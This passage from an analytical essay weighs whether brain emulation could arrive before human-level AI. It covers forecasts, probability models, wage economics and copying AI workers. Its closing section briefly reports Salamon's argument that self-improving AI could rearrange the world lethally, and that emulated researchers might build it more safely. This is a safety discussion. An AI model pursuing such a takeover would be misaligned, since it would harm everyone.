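He also sells AI, and admits that some of his urgent language is meant to get governments' attention. Even so, Todd found that the heads of AI companies had been only slightly too optimistic over the previous 18 months. Things they expected within six months took six to 18 months. Nobody has tested whether forecasts of two to three years slip in the same proportion, but if they do, AGI would arrive in two to nine years.

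The slow forecasts come from a larger group. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 per cent of the tasks, for no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the experts' median date is 2050, with a quarter of the probability before 2039 and a quarter after 2065. The median date from superforecasters, who have strong records on other questions, is 2047. These dates assume that AGI arrives this century, so the experts' overall chance of AGI by 2050 is closer to 40 per cent than 50.

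Todd says that superforecasters had underestimated recent progress more than the experts had, which is a reason to expect AGI earlier than this survey suggests. Recent changes to forecasts also suggest an earlier date. FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* (2026) compares 15 forecasters' dates for roughly the same milestone, when AI can do most purely mental work better, faster and more cheaply than people. Several of them moved their dates later during 2025, but everyone who changed a forecast between January and April 2026 moved it earlier.

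Wiblin thinks fully automated AI research is plausible in 2028, but that a slower path into the mid-2030s is also a real possibility. Developers don't know how much training on checkable tasks, such as programming, improves performance on messy ones. They may also run short of chips, because by 2030 the AI industry will be using such a large share of the world's chip production that it can't keep expanding as fast.

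| Forecaster | What has to arrive | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Hassabis, October 2026 | The full range of human cognitive abilities | 2028 or 2029 |
| Wiblin, July 2026 | Fully automated AI research | Plausible in 2028; possibly the mid-2030s |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | Better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical job | 2050, if before 2100 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | The same | 2047, if before 2100 |
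| Hanson, early 2020s | As good as most humans in every intellectual domain | About 2150 |

Emulation loses the race when a rival transforms the economy, which is not quite the same as any of these events. That could happen some time after the rival exists. *My AI Opinions*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, suggests ten years as a naive median for the gap. Personal computers took about 20 years to spread after most jobs could use them, and AI has so far spread faster. AI might also shorten the gap by helping people adopt it. Emulations would need time to spread as well, so the delay helps them only if employers adopt them faster than they adopt AI.

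### Neuromorphic AI and biological enhancement

Progress toward emulation can also speed up neuromorphic AI, a rival technology, because both draw on the same research. Eth (2017), in *The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence*, traces both to progress in computing and neuroscience. Emulation requires more detail about the brain and probably more computing power. Neuromorphic AI requires a better understanding of the brain's principles, but its builders can skip whatever they don't need, including the scan of a particular person. If researchers worked out how synapses learn, they would remove the largest obstacle to emulation, but they might also give AI developers a better learning rule. The developers could use it immediately, while emulation would still have to wait for the microscopes needed to scan a brain.

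Biological enhancement, such as selecting or editing embryos, is slower. A child born in 2030 probably wouldn't start a research career before the 2050s, and she couldn't be copied. Drugs or implants might enhance adults sooner, but those adults couldn't be copied either. Enhancement could give all the other projects better scientists, but it can't expand the workforce as fast as factories can build computers.

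### The chance that emulation wins

To find f, take each year in turn. Multiply the chance that emulation arrives in that year by the chance that no rival has arrived by then, and add up the results:

f = Σ P(emulation arrives in year t) × P(no rival has arrived by year t)

Suppose, for illustration, that AI is the only serious rival and has a constant yearly chance of arriving, with a median of 10 years from now, so the chance that it has not yet arrived halves every decade. Suppose also that emulation, if it is possible, cannot arrive in the first 20 years, and after that has a constant yearly chance that gives it a median of 40 years.

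| Years from now | Chance that emulation arrives | Average chance that AI has not | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 20 | 0% | – | 0% |
| 20 to 40 | 50% | 14.6% | 7.3% |
| 40 to 60 | 25% | 3.6% | 0.9% |
| After 60 | 25% | 0.5% | 0.1% |
| Total | 100% | | 8.3% |

AI fails to arrive in the first 20 years a quarter of the time. After that, either technology could arrive in any year, but AI's yearly rate is twice that of emulation, so emulation comes first in a third of the remaining cases. This gives emulation a one in twelve chance of coming first, or about 8 per cent. If emulation has only an even chance of being possible, the figure falls to about 4 per cent, close to the 3 per cent from Barnett's Metaculus question.

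The example's arrival dates for emulation are close to those in Sandberg's published model. Counting from 2026, the middle half of the example's dates falls between about 2054 and 2086. In Sandberg's model, it falls between 2053 and 2080. But Sandberg's dates are for the first emulation, and he thinks emulations will start to compete with people only once they cost about a million dollars each. The first cheap emulation could come later, which would lower f.

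The date of AI makes far more difference.

| AI median | Chance of no AI in 20 years | Chance that emulation wins after that | f |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 6% | 20% | 1% |
| 10 years | 25% | 33% | 8% |
| 20 years | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| 30 years | 63% | 60% | 38% |
| 125 years | 90% | 86% | 77% |

The last row roughly matches Hanson's median of 2150 and shows why someone who expected AI that late could reasonably write a book about emulation. Once we include the chance that AGI doesn't arrive this century, the forecasts of the Forecasting Research Institute's experts are closer to the 30-year row, where f is still far from negligible.

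A median alone can also mislead. Someone who gives even chances to the right median for AI being 5 years or 30 has an overall median of about 11 years, almost the same as in the original example. But her f is the average of 1 and 38 per cent, or about 20 per cent. Emulation arrives first mainly in futures where AI turns out to be much harder than it looked, so f depends on how seriously one takes that possibility. Wiblin's doubts about messy tasks and chip supplies are reasons to take it fairly seriously.

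### A long halt to AI

Governments might also stop AI development deliberately. We can assume a 10 per cent chance of a long halt, an 80 per cent chance that emulation, if possible, comes first when there is one, and the same odds as before when there isn't. Then f is 0.9 × 8.3 per cent plus 0.1 × 80 per cent, or 15.5 per cent. With p at one half, the overall chance that emulation comes first rises from about 4 per cent to about 8 per cent, and about half of that total comes from futures with a long halt.

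These two inputs are as illustrative as the others, but an unlikely political event can matter as much as all the ordinary ways emulation could arrive first. A halt is at least conceivable. Wiblin notes that Anthropic, OpenAI and Hassabis have all said they want the world to be able to coordinate a pause, though wanting that ability is very different from pausing for decades.

The halt would have to come early enough for emulation to arrive first. Rodriguez and Cox describe "Plan A", a scenario by the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo in which countries agree to stop in the mid-2030s, once AI outperforms top human experts. By then annual economic growth has already reached about 85 per cent, and by 2036 or 2037 only 8 per cent of Americans have jobs. That halt might last indefinitely, but it would come too late for emulation to arrive before AI.

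The halt in AI would also have to leave emulation research alone. A ban on large computing clusters could block emulations along with AI, since each emulation would need thousands of chips. A general slump in innovation would stop neuroscience too. The notes in The Cognitive Revolution's *From Poetry to Programming* list such a slump, "a several century innovation pause", among the topics Hanson discussed on that podcast. The 80 per cent figure therefore depends on a narrow kind of halt, one that begins before AI can do most jobs, lasts for decades and doesn't stop brain research.

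### Why the two dates are linked

Multiplying the two chances is correct only if the arrival dates of the two technologies are independent. They aren't, because AI would greatly speed up the development of emulation. By the 2026 memo's estimate, if AI arrives first, emulation may follow a year or so later instead of decades later.

This doesn't change which technology arrives first, but it does change what an emulation forecast means. A median of 40 years averages over futures in which AI does much of the work and futures in which scientists work without it. Emulation can come first only in the second kind, where it takes longer to develop. Suppose that without human-level AI the median for emulation is 60 years instead of 40, again with no chance of it arriving in the first 20. There is still a one in four chance that AI hasn't arrived by year 20, but emulation now comes first in only one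 in five of those cases, so f falls from about 8 per cent to 5.

AI could also help emulation, and it doesn't have to reach human level to be useful to neuroscientists. If AI became excellent at science with checkable answers but never learned to do ordinary jobs such as running a shop, it could finish much of the work on emulation while leaving most jobs for emulations to take. Of the futures without a halt, this may be the most favourable to Hanson. The slow laboratory work on how synapses change would still remain, though, and an AI that could direct that work might soon become good at ordinary jobs too.

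Cheaper chips would bring both technologies forward, and a war over Taiwan, where most advanced chips are made, could delay both. A better calculation would replace the second factor in the formula with the probability that no rival has arrived by year t *given that emulation arrives in that year*. Nobody has good figures for that probability, and we can't assume the links between the two arrival dates cancel out.

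### How long emulation would stay ahead

Some of Hanson's critics thought his book wasn't strange enough. They told him that even if emulation came first, ordinary AI would follow a few hours later and leave no em era worth studying. Eth points out that for there to be an em era, ems have to become cheaper than human workers in most jobs, and the economy has to settle into a new pattern, before anyone builds another kind of human-level AI, even though some of the ems will be trying to build it.

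Hanson answered by measuring the interval in economic doublings. He argued that the economy grows mainly through innovation, and that AI is one of many fields of innovation. If AI keeps pace with the rest, a fixed number of doublings separates us from human-level AI, however fast they come. If human-level AI is three centuries away at one doubling every 15 years, it is 20 doublings away. If ems appear after ten of those doublings, an em economy that doubled every month would complete the other ten in ten months. He expects ems to run fast enough to fit a career of a century or more into each doubling, so they would experience at least ten centuries in those ten months, which he thinks is enough for a whole age of cultural change.

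The calculation assumes that AI still has 150 years to go at the old pace, and recent progress has weakened that assumption more than any other. Going from a doubling every 15 years to one every month speeds everything up 180 times, so an AI that was two years away arrives in four days. In the illustrative race above, the median time left until AI is always ten years, even at the moment when emulation wins, and the speedup shortens that to about 20 days. The chance that AI has at least 150 years to go in that race is one in 33,000. For someone who leans towards the 30-year median, the interval would be about two months. A new em economy wouldn't double every month from its first day, so the real interval would be somewhat longer, but by Hanson's own method his critics are close to right whenever AI is near.

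**Whether AI keeps pace with everything else.** Critics also imagined a million ems of the best researchers concentrating on AI research, each a hundred times as productive as the average researcher and running at a million times human speed. Together they would put in 100 billion times the effort of a thousand average researchers today, enough to make three centuries of progress in a tenth of a second.

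Hanson replied that an em at a million times human speed costs at least a million times as much to run. The team would therefore cost as much as a trillion ordinary ems, which is more than a hundred times the world's present population. An economy that began with as many ems as there are people now would have to double about seven times to reach a trillion, even if it then put all of them on this project, so an em era would have to come first.

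Hanson also argued that extra researchers bring diminishing returns. Most innovation comes from outside formal research, and in some measured cases progress grew with roughly the square root of the number of researchers. But the square root of 100 billion is about 316,000, and at that speed three centuries of progress would still take only about eight hours. If the critics' team were affordable, their conclusion would hold even under Hanson's rule. The em era is therefore protected by the cost of the team, and less so when AI is close, because a far smaller team could finish the job.

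Hanson also argued that ems could speed up other fields just as much, except those that have to wait for physical processes. AI research may be one of these exceptions. Wiblin thinks a company that replaced all its researchers with AI might only double its rate of progress, because experiments need chips as well as ideas, though he allows that the increase could be tenfold or twentyfold. A shortage of chips would also hold back a company staffed by ems, because its experiments would compete with the ems themselves for hardware.

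**What AI developers could learn from ems.** Hanson doubted that inspecting an emulated brain would even double the speed of AI research. He compared such inspection to learning to program by reading someone's tangled code. That comparison is weaker now than it was in 2016, because developers can train one neural network to imitate another without understanding either, and an emulation would provide a complete record of every signal in a working brain. The memo's author guesses that engineers could, at moderate cost, train a network that is cheaper to run to copy a few seconds of an emulation's behaviour, but he is much less confident about behaviour over months or years. Success would produce something like neuromorphic AI, which employers might prefer to the ems it came from.

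**Growth without innovation.** Hanson makes a good argument that much of an em economy's growth would come from building more ems, which requires no new ideas. If half of the growth came this way, AI would advance only half as far each time the economy doubled, so progress that would have taken ten doublings would take 20. His explanation for the economy's fast growth suggests that the share could be well above half at first, because it relies on factories making workers as quickly as machines. He also expected slower progress in computer hardware to hold AI back. That prediction has been less accurate, because companies have made up for the slowdown by spending more. According to Wiblin, the world's available computing power for AI now triples every year.

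An interval of ten months would hold ten centuries of experience only if ems ran about a thousand times faster than people. At the memo's limit of about five times human speed, it would hold only about four years, which is too short for a civilisation to develop its own manners and religions. Slower growth would make the interval longer. If the economy doubled once a year, which is the cap that countries agree on in Plan A, ten doublings would take ten years, or 50 years of experience at five times human speed.

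If a ban halted AI research, the length of the em era would no longer depend on how much research was left before human-level AI. Human-level AI could be two years of research away and stay there for decades, provided that the ban held. The ban would have to bind ems as well as people, and employers who wanted something cheaper than an em could copy as many em engineers as they needed to build it.

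## What remains of the analysis if emulation never comes or comes after AI

Anyone who expects human-level AI within a decade or so should expect emulation to come after AI or not at all. The value of Hanson's analysis then depends mainly on t1 and t2, the shares of it that stay useful in those two cases. Both shares depend partly on what delays or prevents emulation, since only some obstacles would also hold back AI.

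### What each kind of failure would mean for AI

If Penrose is right that thought is uncomputable, AI on digital computers should meet the same limit as an emulation, because both can only compute. People would then keep whatever jobs depend on the uncomputable part of thought, though it is hard to say which jobs those would be. Penrose's main example was mathematical insight. Recent AI progress shows that employers can get a good deal of mathematics from computers, even if neurons do something in mathematical insight that no computer can calculate.

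*The Singularity* (Chalmers, 2010) points out that if the brain is a physical mechanism that exploits unusual quantum processes, as Penrose believes, engineers might one day get round the limit by building machines that exploit them too. But Hanson's economics might not apply to such machines, because employers can copy a worker only if they can read out its state, and quantum theory rules out an exact copy of an unknown quantum state.

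A non-physical mind that acts on neurons would be a bigger problem for AI. Chalmers is sympathetic to some forms of dualism, the view that consciousness is something beyond the physical, but he sees little evidence that a non-physical mind moves neurons in ways nobody could reproduce. He accepts that human-level AI may be impossible if it does.

The obstacles that look most serious today are more mundane. An emulation might need more chemical detail than anyone can scan, or update rules that nobody can work out. AI developers don't face these problems, because they don't have to reproduce a brain. A pocket calculator multiplies without a model of the neurons a person uses to do the same. Neuromorphic AI might lose a source of ideas, but other kinds of AI would be unaffected.

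If emulations worked but felt nothing, the economic analysis would still hold, but the ethics would change. Em poverty would harm nobody, and the main moral question would be whether biological humans own enough of the economy to live on, so a government would think about who owns the hardware. If ems are conscious, it matters a great deal whether a life of long hours at Hanson's low wages is worth living, and a government might consider a minimum wage for them.

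Mandelbaum worries that uploads without feelings would lack motives. If correct, this would also undermine the economic analysis of uploads, but it wouldn't apply to AI. *Everything and More* allows that cars and calculators do things without being motivated, because motivated people design and use them. Developers likewise train AI for a purpose, whereas nobody designs an upload for one.

Emulations might also work but always cost far more than the people they could replace. A few customers might still pay for one particular mind, such as a dying scientist's, but this would barely affect the labour market. AI could be cheap even then. By the 2026 memo's estimate, the 20,000 chips that run one emulation could run 1,250 to 2,500 copies of a leading AI model at the same time.

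### Chalmers's argument from emulation to AI

For some philosophers, emulation has mattered less as a technology than as a reason to believe that human-level AI is possible. Chalmers's version of the argument has three premises:

1. The human brain is a machine.
2. People will be able to emulate this machine before long.
3. If they emulate it, there will be AI.

Chalmers concludes that there will be AI before long, meaning within centuries, unless a disaster or a deliberate decision prevents it. He defines a machine as a complex system whose parts interact according to laws, and AI as a system at least as intelligent as an average human. He measures intelligence only by outputs, so Searle and Block can accept his conclusion and still deny that the system has a mind.

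The second premise is the weakest. Chalmers argues that a computer could simulate the brain's physics to any desired accuracy, which shows at most that emulation is possible in principle. To support "within centuries", he relies on steady progress in biology, to which he sees no obvious limit. Someone who thinks emulation will always need too much detail or cost too much can accept the argument about physics and still reject the timeline.

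Chalmers argues for the possibility of AI from evolution as well as from emulation, so his case would still have support if there were a lasting obstacle to emulation. Prinz (2013), who criticises his wider argument, summarises the case as resting on emulation. In the argument from evolution, Chalmers reasons that evolution produced human-level intelligence without foresight, so people, who have foresight, should be able to produce it too, and probably faster. He lists machine learning and artificial evolution as other routes to AI.

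If the emulation argument fails, the effect on the case for AI depends on which premise is false. If the brain is a machine but nobody can copy it in practice, the argument from evolution is unaffected. If the brain isn't a machine, both arguments are weaker, because evolution may have relied on something that engineers can't reproduce. If emulations would behave intelligently but feel nothing, both arguments still apply to what AI can do.

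The evolutionary argument has a weakness that the emulation argument lacks. Evolution may have needed extraordinary luck to produce intelligence, as Chalmers acknowledges, and we could only find ourselves in a world where it had succeeded, however unlikely that was. Emulation would avoid this problem because it copies a brain that already exists. This was a substantial advantage in 2010, when Chalmers thought that software was the biggest bottleneck, that nobody had come close to finding the right algorithms, and that human-level AI within three decades would be a surprise.

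The case for human-level AI depends much less on emulation now. Developers have learned to train capable networks that they don't understand, so emulation is no longer the only approach that doesn't require understanding intelligence. The best evidence for human-level AI is therefore what trained systems can already do. Without emulation, we would lose a fallback in case training stalls well short of human level.

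The argument for superintelligence depends even less on emulation. Chalmers calls a method "extendible" if people can easily improve it to get more intelligent systems. Machine learning probably qualifies, but emulation doesn't clearly do so, because beyond a certain point a better emulation is only a more faithful copy of the same person. Faster or modified emulations might speed up research on superintelligence, but Chalmers thinks some other method would have to produce it.

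### The six predictions without emulation

Most of Hanson's six predictions combine a claim about software, which can apply to AI workers, with a claim about people, which usually can't.

| Prediction | Rests on | If emulation never comes | If AI comes first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying a worker costs only the hardware | Workers are software | Carries over to AI workers | Already true of AI; employers may not want copies of ems |
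| Wages fall towards the cost of running a worker | Cheap copies and competition | Carries over to work that AI can do, but average human pay need not fall | AI sets the wage, and ems find work only where they do the job more cheaply |
| The economy doubles in about a month | Factories that make workers as fast as machines | The mechanism carries over if robots do the physical work; the date and the speed remain open | AI causes the boom, and ems add little |
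| Minds run at different speeds | Cost proportional to speed, plus the length of a human career | Variable speed carries over; the typical speed of 1,000 does not | Ems still vary in speed, but AI sets the pace of work |
| Most workers are copies of a few hundred people | Costly scans, cheap copies and unequal talent | Becomes "most AI workers are copies of a few models" | Holds only for ems that compete for jobs |
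| Motives and habits stay human | Copied brains that nobody can redesign | Fails, apart from habits that AI picks up from human writing | Holds at first, but AI might learn to redesign ems |

### Copies of AI workers

In his January 2025 essay *What fully automated firms will look like*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel considers how copying AI workers would change companies. He says he isn't writing about emulations, but many of his conclusions could come from *The Age of Em*. A company that has an AI with the skills of its best engineer can make a million copies of it. The cost of training is spread over all the copies, so very deep expertise becomes affordable. The company can also copy a whole team that works well together. Google could replace all 30,000 of its middle managers with copies of an AI chief executive.

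In Patel's firms, unlike Hanson's, workers can merge. Two copies of an em diverge once made, and nobody knows how to combine their memories into one mind. Patel expects the central AI of a firm to send out specialised copies and absorb what they learn, through summaries or direct changes to its own network. Knowledge could then spread through a firm almost immediately, whereas an em clan would have to teach it. A firm made of software could also copy itself whole, including its culture and staff.

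He gives this picture only a 25 per cent chance of being roughly right. The copying is the most likely part, because developers already run many copies of one model. Merging is more speculative. If AI workers merge easily, Hanson's work is less useful here, because an economist can't describe them as a population of separate individuals, as Hanson does with ems.

The number of copies still depends on hardware. *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* (2026), a post on a personal blog, estimates that the world's chips could run about 6.8 million AI workers in early 2026, each working a 40-hour week and writing 100 tokens (word fragments) per second. That is about one for every 500 human workers, and the estimate doesn't show that any of them could do a whole job. It suggests that even if copying is free, AI workers will not greatly increase the supply of labour until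 there are far more chips.

### What AI workers would do to wages

Hanson's wage argument also applies to AI, in a modified form. If an employer can rent software to do a job, no worker who offers the same service can charge more than the software costs. *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (2026) derives this in a model with several kinds of worker. While firms are switching to AI, the pay of the workers it can replace equals the price of AI. Afterwards, those workers move into building AI. In Hanson's scenario, moving would not free them from the limit on their wages, because copies could do that work too.

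Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, works out what would happen in the long run. He is an economist at Yale and sits on an advisory council for the AI company Anthropic. In his model, people or computers can do any kind of work, and their contributions add up:

work done = L + Q/α

L is human labour, Q is the amount of computing, and α is the computing needed to do one person's share of that work. Restrepo defines AGI as the knowledge that makes α finite for every kind of work. Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in *Discussion*, commend him for defining it in economic terms. The definition doesn't depend on how the software was made, so an em is a worker with a particular α. A working emulation would guarantee Restrepo's starting point for mental work, because it would show that computers can do all of it with a finite amount of computing.

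He then divides work into two kinds. The economy can't keep growing without more "bottleneck" work, such as producing energy or food, but it can grow without more "supplementary" work, which might include crafts or hospitality. As computing grows without limit, computers take on all the bottleneck work. People can still do some of it alongside them, and some supplementary work may stay entirely human. If all work is bottleneck work, total output becomes

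Y = A × (Q + human labour measured in computing)

where A is the output from one unit of computing. A worker then earns A × α, the value of the computing that she saves. People in supplementary jobs earn less than it would cost to automate their work, because otherwise somebody would automate it.

Hanson and Restrepo both tie wages to the cost of computing, but they seem to disagree about how high wages would be. Hanson thinks biological humans couldn't live on em wages, while Restrepo finds that human wages stay positive and are higher on average than before AGI.

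A made-up example shows how both could be right. Suppose a basket of goods takes one hour of office work and one hour of physical work, and computers and robots can do either for one unit of computing. The basket costs two units. An hour of office work saves one unit, so it is worth half a basket. If better technology halves the cost of automating both kinds of work, the basket's price also halves, and the hour still buys half a basket. If instead office work becomes 100 times cheaper to automate and physical work doesn't, the basket costs 1.01 units and an hour of office work saves only 0.01. The office worker's pay falls to about a hundredth of a basket, and the physical worker's rises to nearly a whole one. Average pay is unchanged, but someone who can do only office work earns about a fiftieth of what they did before.

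Hanson's prediction about humans fits the last case. People need food and housing, and cheap thinking may lower the price of these much less than the price of the hardware and power an em needs. Restrepo's result about average wages also depends on his model having no inputs other than human skill and computing, though he sometimes counts energy as part of computing. If people had to compete with machines for something scarce, such as land, the average wage could fall as well.

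*Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) compares mental and physical work, drawing on Moravec's observation that things people find easy, such as walking or picking up a cup, can take far more computing than mathematics. If physical bottleneck work needs enough computing, people keep doing it for a long time and labour keeps a share of income. They keep doing it forever only if the world's computing stops growing or no amount of computing would be enough. For Hanson's analysis, this means wages could collapse for programmers decades before they do for plumbers. Emulation makes such a gap less likely, because an em of a plumber already knows how to use its hands and needs only a good robot body.

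*Artificial General Intelligence and the End of Human Employment* (2025) reaches the starker conclusion that human wages fall to zero, but this doesn't follow from the paper's equation. In that equation, output is human labour times AI labour, each raised to a power. If the exponent on human labour is less than one, as is usual, the wage of the remaining workers rises as their number shrinks. Multiplying the two kinds of labour assumes that each makes the other more productive, so a model in which AI replaces workers has to add them, as Restrepo does.

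Even perfect substitutes might not replace people whom customers specifically want. Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026) considers "human-intrinsic" goods, such as a concert that audiences value because people are playing. Suppose a consumer's satisfaction from machine-made goods K and human labour L is

u = 10(1 − e^(−K)) + (1 − e^(−L))

Machines can give her ten times as much satisfaction as labour can, but satisfaction from each has a limit, and she gets closer to the limit for machines as they multiply. With L fixed at 1, labour's share of spending rises from about 9 per cent when K is 1 to 52 per cent when K is 5 and 99 per cent when K is 10. A mild preference for human company could therefore turn almost all paid work into some kind of performance.

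Forethought instead concludes that labour's share of income will probably approach zero in the long run, although wages themselves might rise. Things other than human labour will stay scarce too, including natural beaches and raw materials. Spending on wars and lawsuits may never reach a ceiling, because each side wants to outspend its opponent. Enjoying a human performance also takes time away from machine-made entertainment that may be much better. These objections are reasonable, but they depend on guesses about what very rich people would want.

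So far, the labour market provides little evidence either way. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market* describes one study in which unemployment rose less among workers in jobs more exposed to AI. In another, job advertisements fell more in exposed occupations, but the decline had started in 2022. One would expect mixed results while AI can do parts of many jobs but few whole ones, and Hanson's argument is about whole workers.

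### Growth and speed

Restrepo's model supports Hanson's mechanism for fast growth, but not his figure of a month for the economy's doubling time. In the model, once computers do all the bottleneck work, output grows at the same rate as computing. But Restrepo takes the growth of computing as given, while Hanson derives it from how fast factories can reproduce their own equipment. If output followed AI computing at its recent pace of tripling every year, the economy would double about every seven and a half months. That is still much slower than Hanson's boom, and the limited supply of chips makes even the recent pace hard to sustain.

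Restrepo's figures suggest that his long run is years away. He puts the world's computing capacity at about 10^21 calculations per second, and a human brain's at 10^16 to 10^18. Eight billion brains would then have 80,000 to 8 million times the capacity of the world's computers. If replacing human work takes that much computing, his upper limit on labour's share of income stays above half until the world's computing capacity has grown by the same factor. If capacity tripled every year, that would take 10 to 15 years. It would take less time if AI could do the work with less computing than a brain uses.

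Hanson's analysis of physical production is harder to apply to AI. His monthly doubling requires workers who can build and run factories, and ems with robot bodies could start with the skills of experienced engineers and technicians. AI that is excellent at mathematics but poor at running a shop couldn't replace them. An AI boom could therefore begin in software years before capable robots are available, whereas Hanson's would begin with workers who can do nearly everything.

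AI can also run at different speeds. Patel expects firms to buy the most computing for their most important decisions, and suggests that Google might sensibly spend $100 billion a year on an AI chief executive. This resembles Hanson's prediction that managers run fast. But much of the money would go toward examining thousands of alternatives at once, which a single em could not do at any speed. Hanson's estimate that a typical em runs at 1,000 times human speed has no counterpart for AI, because it depends on the length of an em's career, and an AI worker whose skills go out of date can get an update.

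### Motives

The prediction that motives stay human depends on emulation more than the others do. Hanson told Horgan that people who write a program directly can encode its desires explicitly, whereas ems inherit theirs from evolution. Current AI fits neither description, because developers train it on human writing and then adjust its behaviour. It picks up some human habits this way without being a copy of a human brain.

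*An Economy of AI Agents* reports that language models can act much like the rational agents in economics textbooks when they make choices about risk and time, and that where they don't, their biases may resemble human ones. The paper still advises against taking a model of human workers and relabeling the workers as AI agents. There is little evidence about how AI agents behave, recent work disputes whether they have stable preferences, and hardly anyone has studied whether they have stable beliefs.

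This weakens several of Hanson's arguments that seem to be about software. His wage floor depends on the lowest pay a copy will accept. An AI worker needs no inducement, so its owner pays for the computing and keeps the rest of the revenue. Ems might also demand political rights, and they save, spend and retire on their earnings. With AI workers as they exist now, those earnings would go to whoever owns the software and the chips.

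Patel assumes that copies of an AI manager pursue the firm's interests, which would remove the usual conflict between employers and staff. A firm of ems could test a person thoroughly and rely on what people already know about human character, but a firm of AI workers has no such experience. Patel's assumption therefore needs separate evidence.

Hanson's account of em culture is even less useful in a world without emulations. He expects ems to return to the attitudes of farming societies, including their religious ones, and to form classes by how fast they run. He reasons from how humans have responded to poverty and competition, and that reasoning could be sound without applying to software with different motives.

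The predictions about copying carry over best, followed by those about wages and growth. But someone studying AI could reach some of these without Hanson's book. Restrepo derives the link between wages and computing without assuming anything about brains, and Patel reaches many of the same conclusions about copying. Since t2 measures what the em analysis adds in a world without ems, results that economists can now derive directly from AI shouldn't count for much. Hanson's more detailed work on organisations made of copies could still add something where it doesn't depend on human loyalties.

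### Could late emulations win jobs back from AI?

If emulation comes late rather than never, Hanson has a further argument for t1. He thinks ems would take back many jobs that people had already lost to software. He argues that an old technology lasts longer when the new one's average advantage is small compared with how much that advantage varies between uses. Asphalt replaced gravel on nearly all busy roads, but builders still use wood long after steel arrived. Mental work and the programs that do it are extremely varied, so Hanson expects brains to stay better at some of this work for a long time.

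Computers' one nearly universal advantage over brains is that their hardware keeps improving. Emulation would remove this advantage by running brain software on the same hardware. Hanson also thinks brain software is unusually good at integrating knowledge and forming abstractions. Engineers build programs from separate modules, which is quicker but makes the programs go out of date sooner. He expects AI to improve through many small steps across many tasks, and thinks a single team is very unlikely to find an insight that lets software do nearly everything at once.

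The 2026 memo's author thinks emulations would almost never be worth running as workers. A leading AI model can write a 2,000-word document for a few cents, while an emulation would take several hours at $40,000 an hour. He expects the world to have the equivalent of 40 million H100 chips by the end of 2026, which together could run only about 2,000 emulations.

He thinks better hardware wouldn't close the whole gap. Evolution had to work with slow chemistry, and much of the brain handles things office work doesn't need, such as controlling the body. A faithful emulation would have to reproduce all of this. Even a simplified network trained to imitate an emulation would inherit some of the waste, so he expects purpose-built AI to do almost any mental task better and more cheaply. The exception is work that specifically requires a human, or one particular human.

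Some of this disagreement arises because the memo covers the first emulations, soon after AGI, whereas Hanson's claim applies only after the price of an em has fallen to that of the median worker. But by then ems would be competing with AI, so being cheaper than humans wouldn't be enough to get them hired. An employer who can choose between an em at $10 an hour and an AI at ten cents an hour will pick the em only if the AI would take more than 100 times as long or couldn't do the job.

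Hanson and the memo's author disagree about whether, once ems are cheap, brain software will still do a large class of valuable mental tasks more cheaply than any AI. Hanson thinks it will because tasks and programs vary so much. The memo's author doubts it because he expects the same AI progress that makes emulation possible to make AI outperform brains at almost every task.

Hanson's rule about old technologies lets us roughly estimate this. Suppose AI's cost advantage across tasks follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. The table gives the share of tasks that ems would still do more cheaply than AI. In the tenfold and hundredfold columns, one standard deviation is a factor of ten and a hundred, respectively.

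| AI's typical cost advantage | Advantage varies tenfold | Advantage varies hundredfold |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 16% | 31% |
| 100 times | 2% | 16% |
| 1,000 times | 0.1% | 7% |

If ems' share of world income matches their share of tasks, they could earn the 10 per cent that Hanson considers enough even if AI is typically 100 times cheaper, provided that AI's cost advantage varies enough between tasks. Cheaper chips wouldn't change this result much, because they would help both ems and AI, but better AI software would.

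AI's uneven record in 2026 suggests that its ability relative to people varies widely across mental tasks, which gives Hanson some support. But the comparison has to be made when ems become cheap. If emulation comes late because AI has to do the research for it, that AI will already have done years of messy laboratory work, and may be hundreds of times worse than a person at few mental tasks. In that case the memo's argument is better. Hanson's is stronger if software takes over most mental work but stops improving at the rest, leaving human neuroscientists to finish emulation slowly.

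The distinction matters because "after AI" can describe either of these futures. If AI can do nearly all mental work for less than an em costs, ems can take back almost none of that work. The wage and clan predictions then apply at most to a small market in which customers insist on a person, and even those customers may prefer someone with a biological body.

Some people might want to become emulations even if no employer wanted to hire them. Chalmers (2014) argues in *Mind Uploading* that people who want to match the speed and capacity of non-biological systems will probably have to give up their biological brains entirely, perhaps by uploading and then enhancing themselves. These emulations would live on savings or public support rather than wages, so competition for jobs wouldn't leave only copies of a few hundred workaholics. Those who enhanced themselves wouldn't keep ordinary human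 minds for long. Hanson's work on what it costs to run a mind at different speeds would still apply, because the emulations would have to pay for their own hardware.

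## Should anyone try to make emulation come first?

Funders and governments can try to change whether emulation or human-level AI arrives first. Transition analysis would be most useful if it could guide decisions like this. The main proposal is to speed up emulation research so that emulation comes first. Its supporters still expect AI to be built eventually, but they hope that emulated researchers would build it more safely than biological researchers would.

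People still take the proposal seriously. Shorter AI timelines have led some people to ask whether a big push could bring emulation forward, according to Foresight Institute's *2024 Foresight Neurotech, BCI and WBE for Safe AI Workshop* (2024), the announcement of a meeting that Sandberg co-hosted in Berkeley. But if AI does arrive sooner, the push has less time to work.

### The case for emulation first

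Salamon argued in *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk on joint work with Carl Shulman, that human-level AI is dangerous because developers could copy it, move it to faster hardware and set it to improve its own design. A system that powerful could rearrange the world to suit its goals, and most such rearrangements would kill everyone. An emulation, by contrast, would start with human goals and behave in ways people already know something about.

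She doesn't expect a world of emulations to last. If biological researchers can design human-level AI, emulated researchers can design it faster, so the era would end either in AI or in a permanent halt to the research. She claims that the transition to AI would probably go better if emulated people carried it out.

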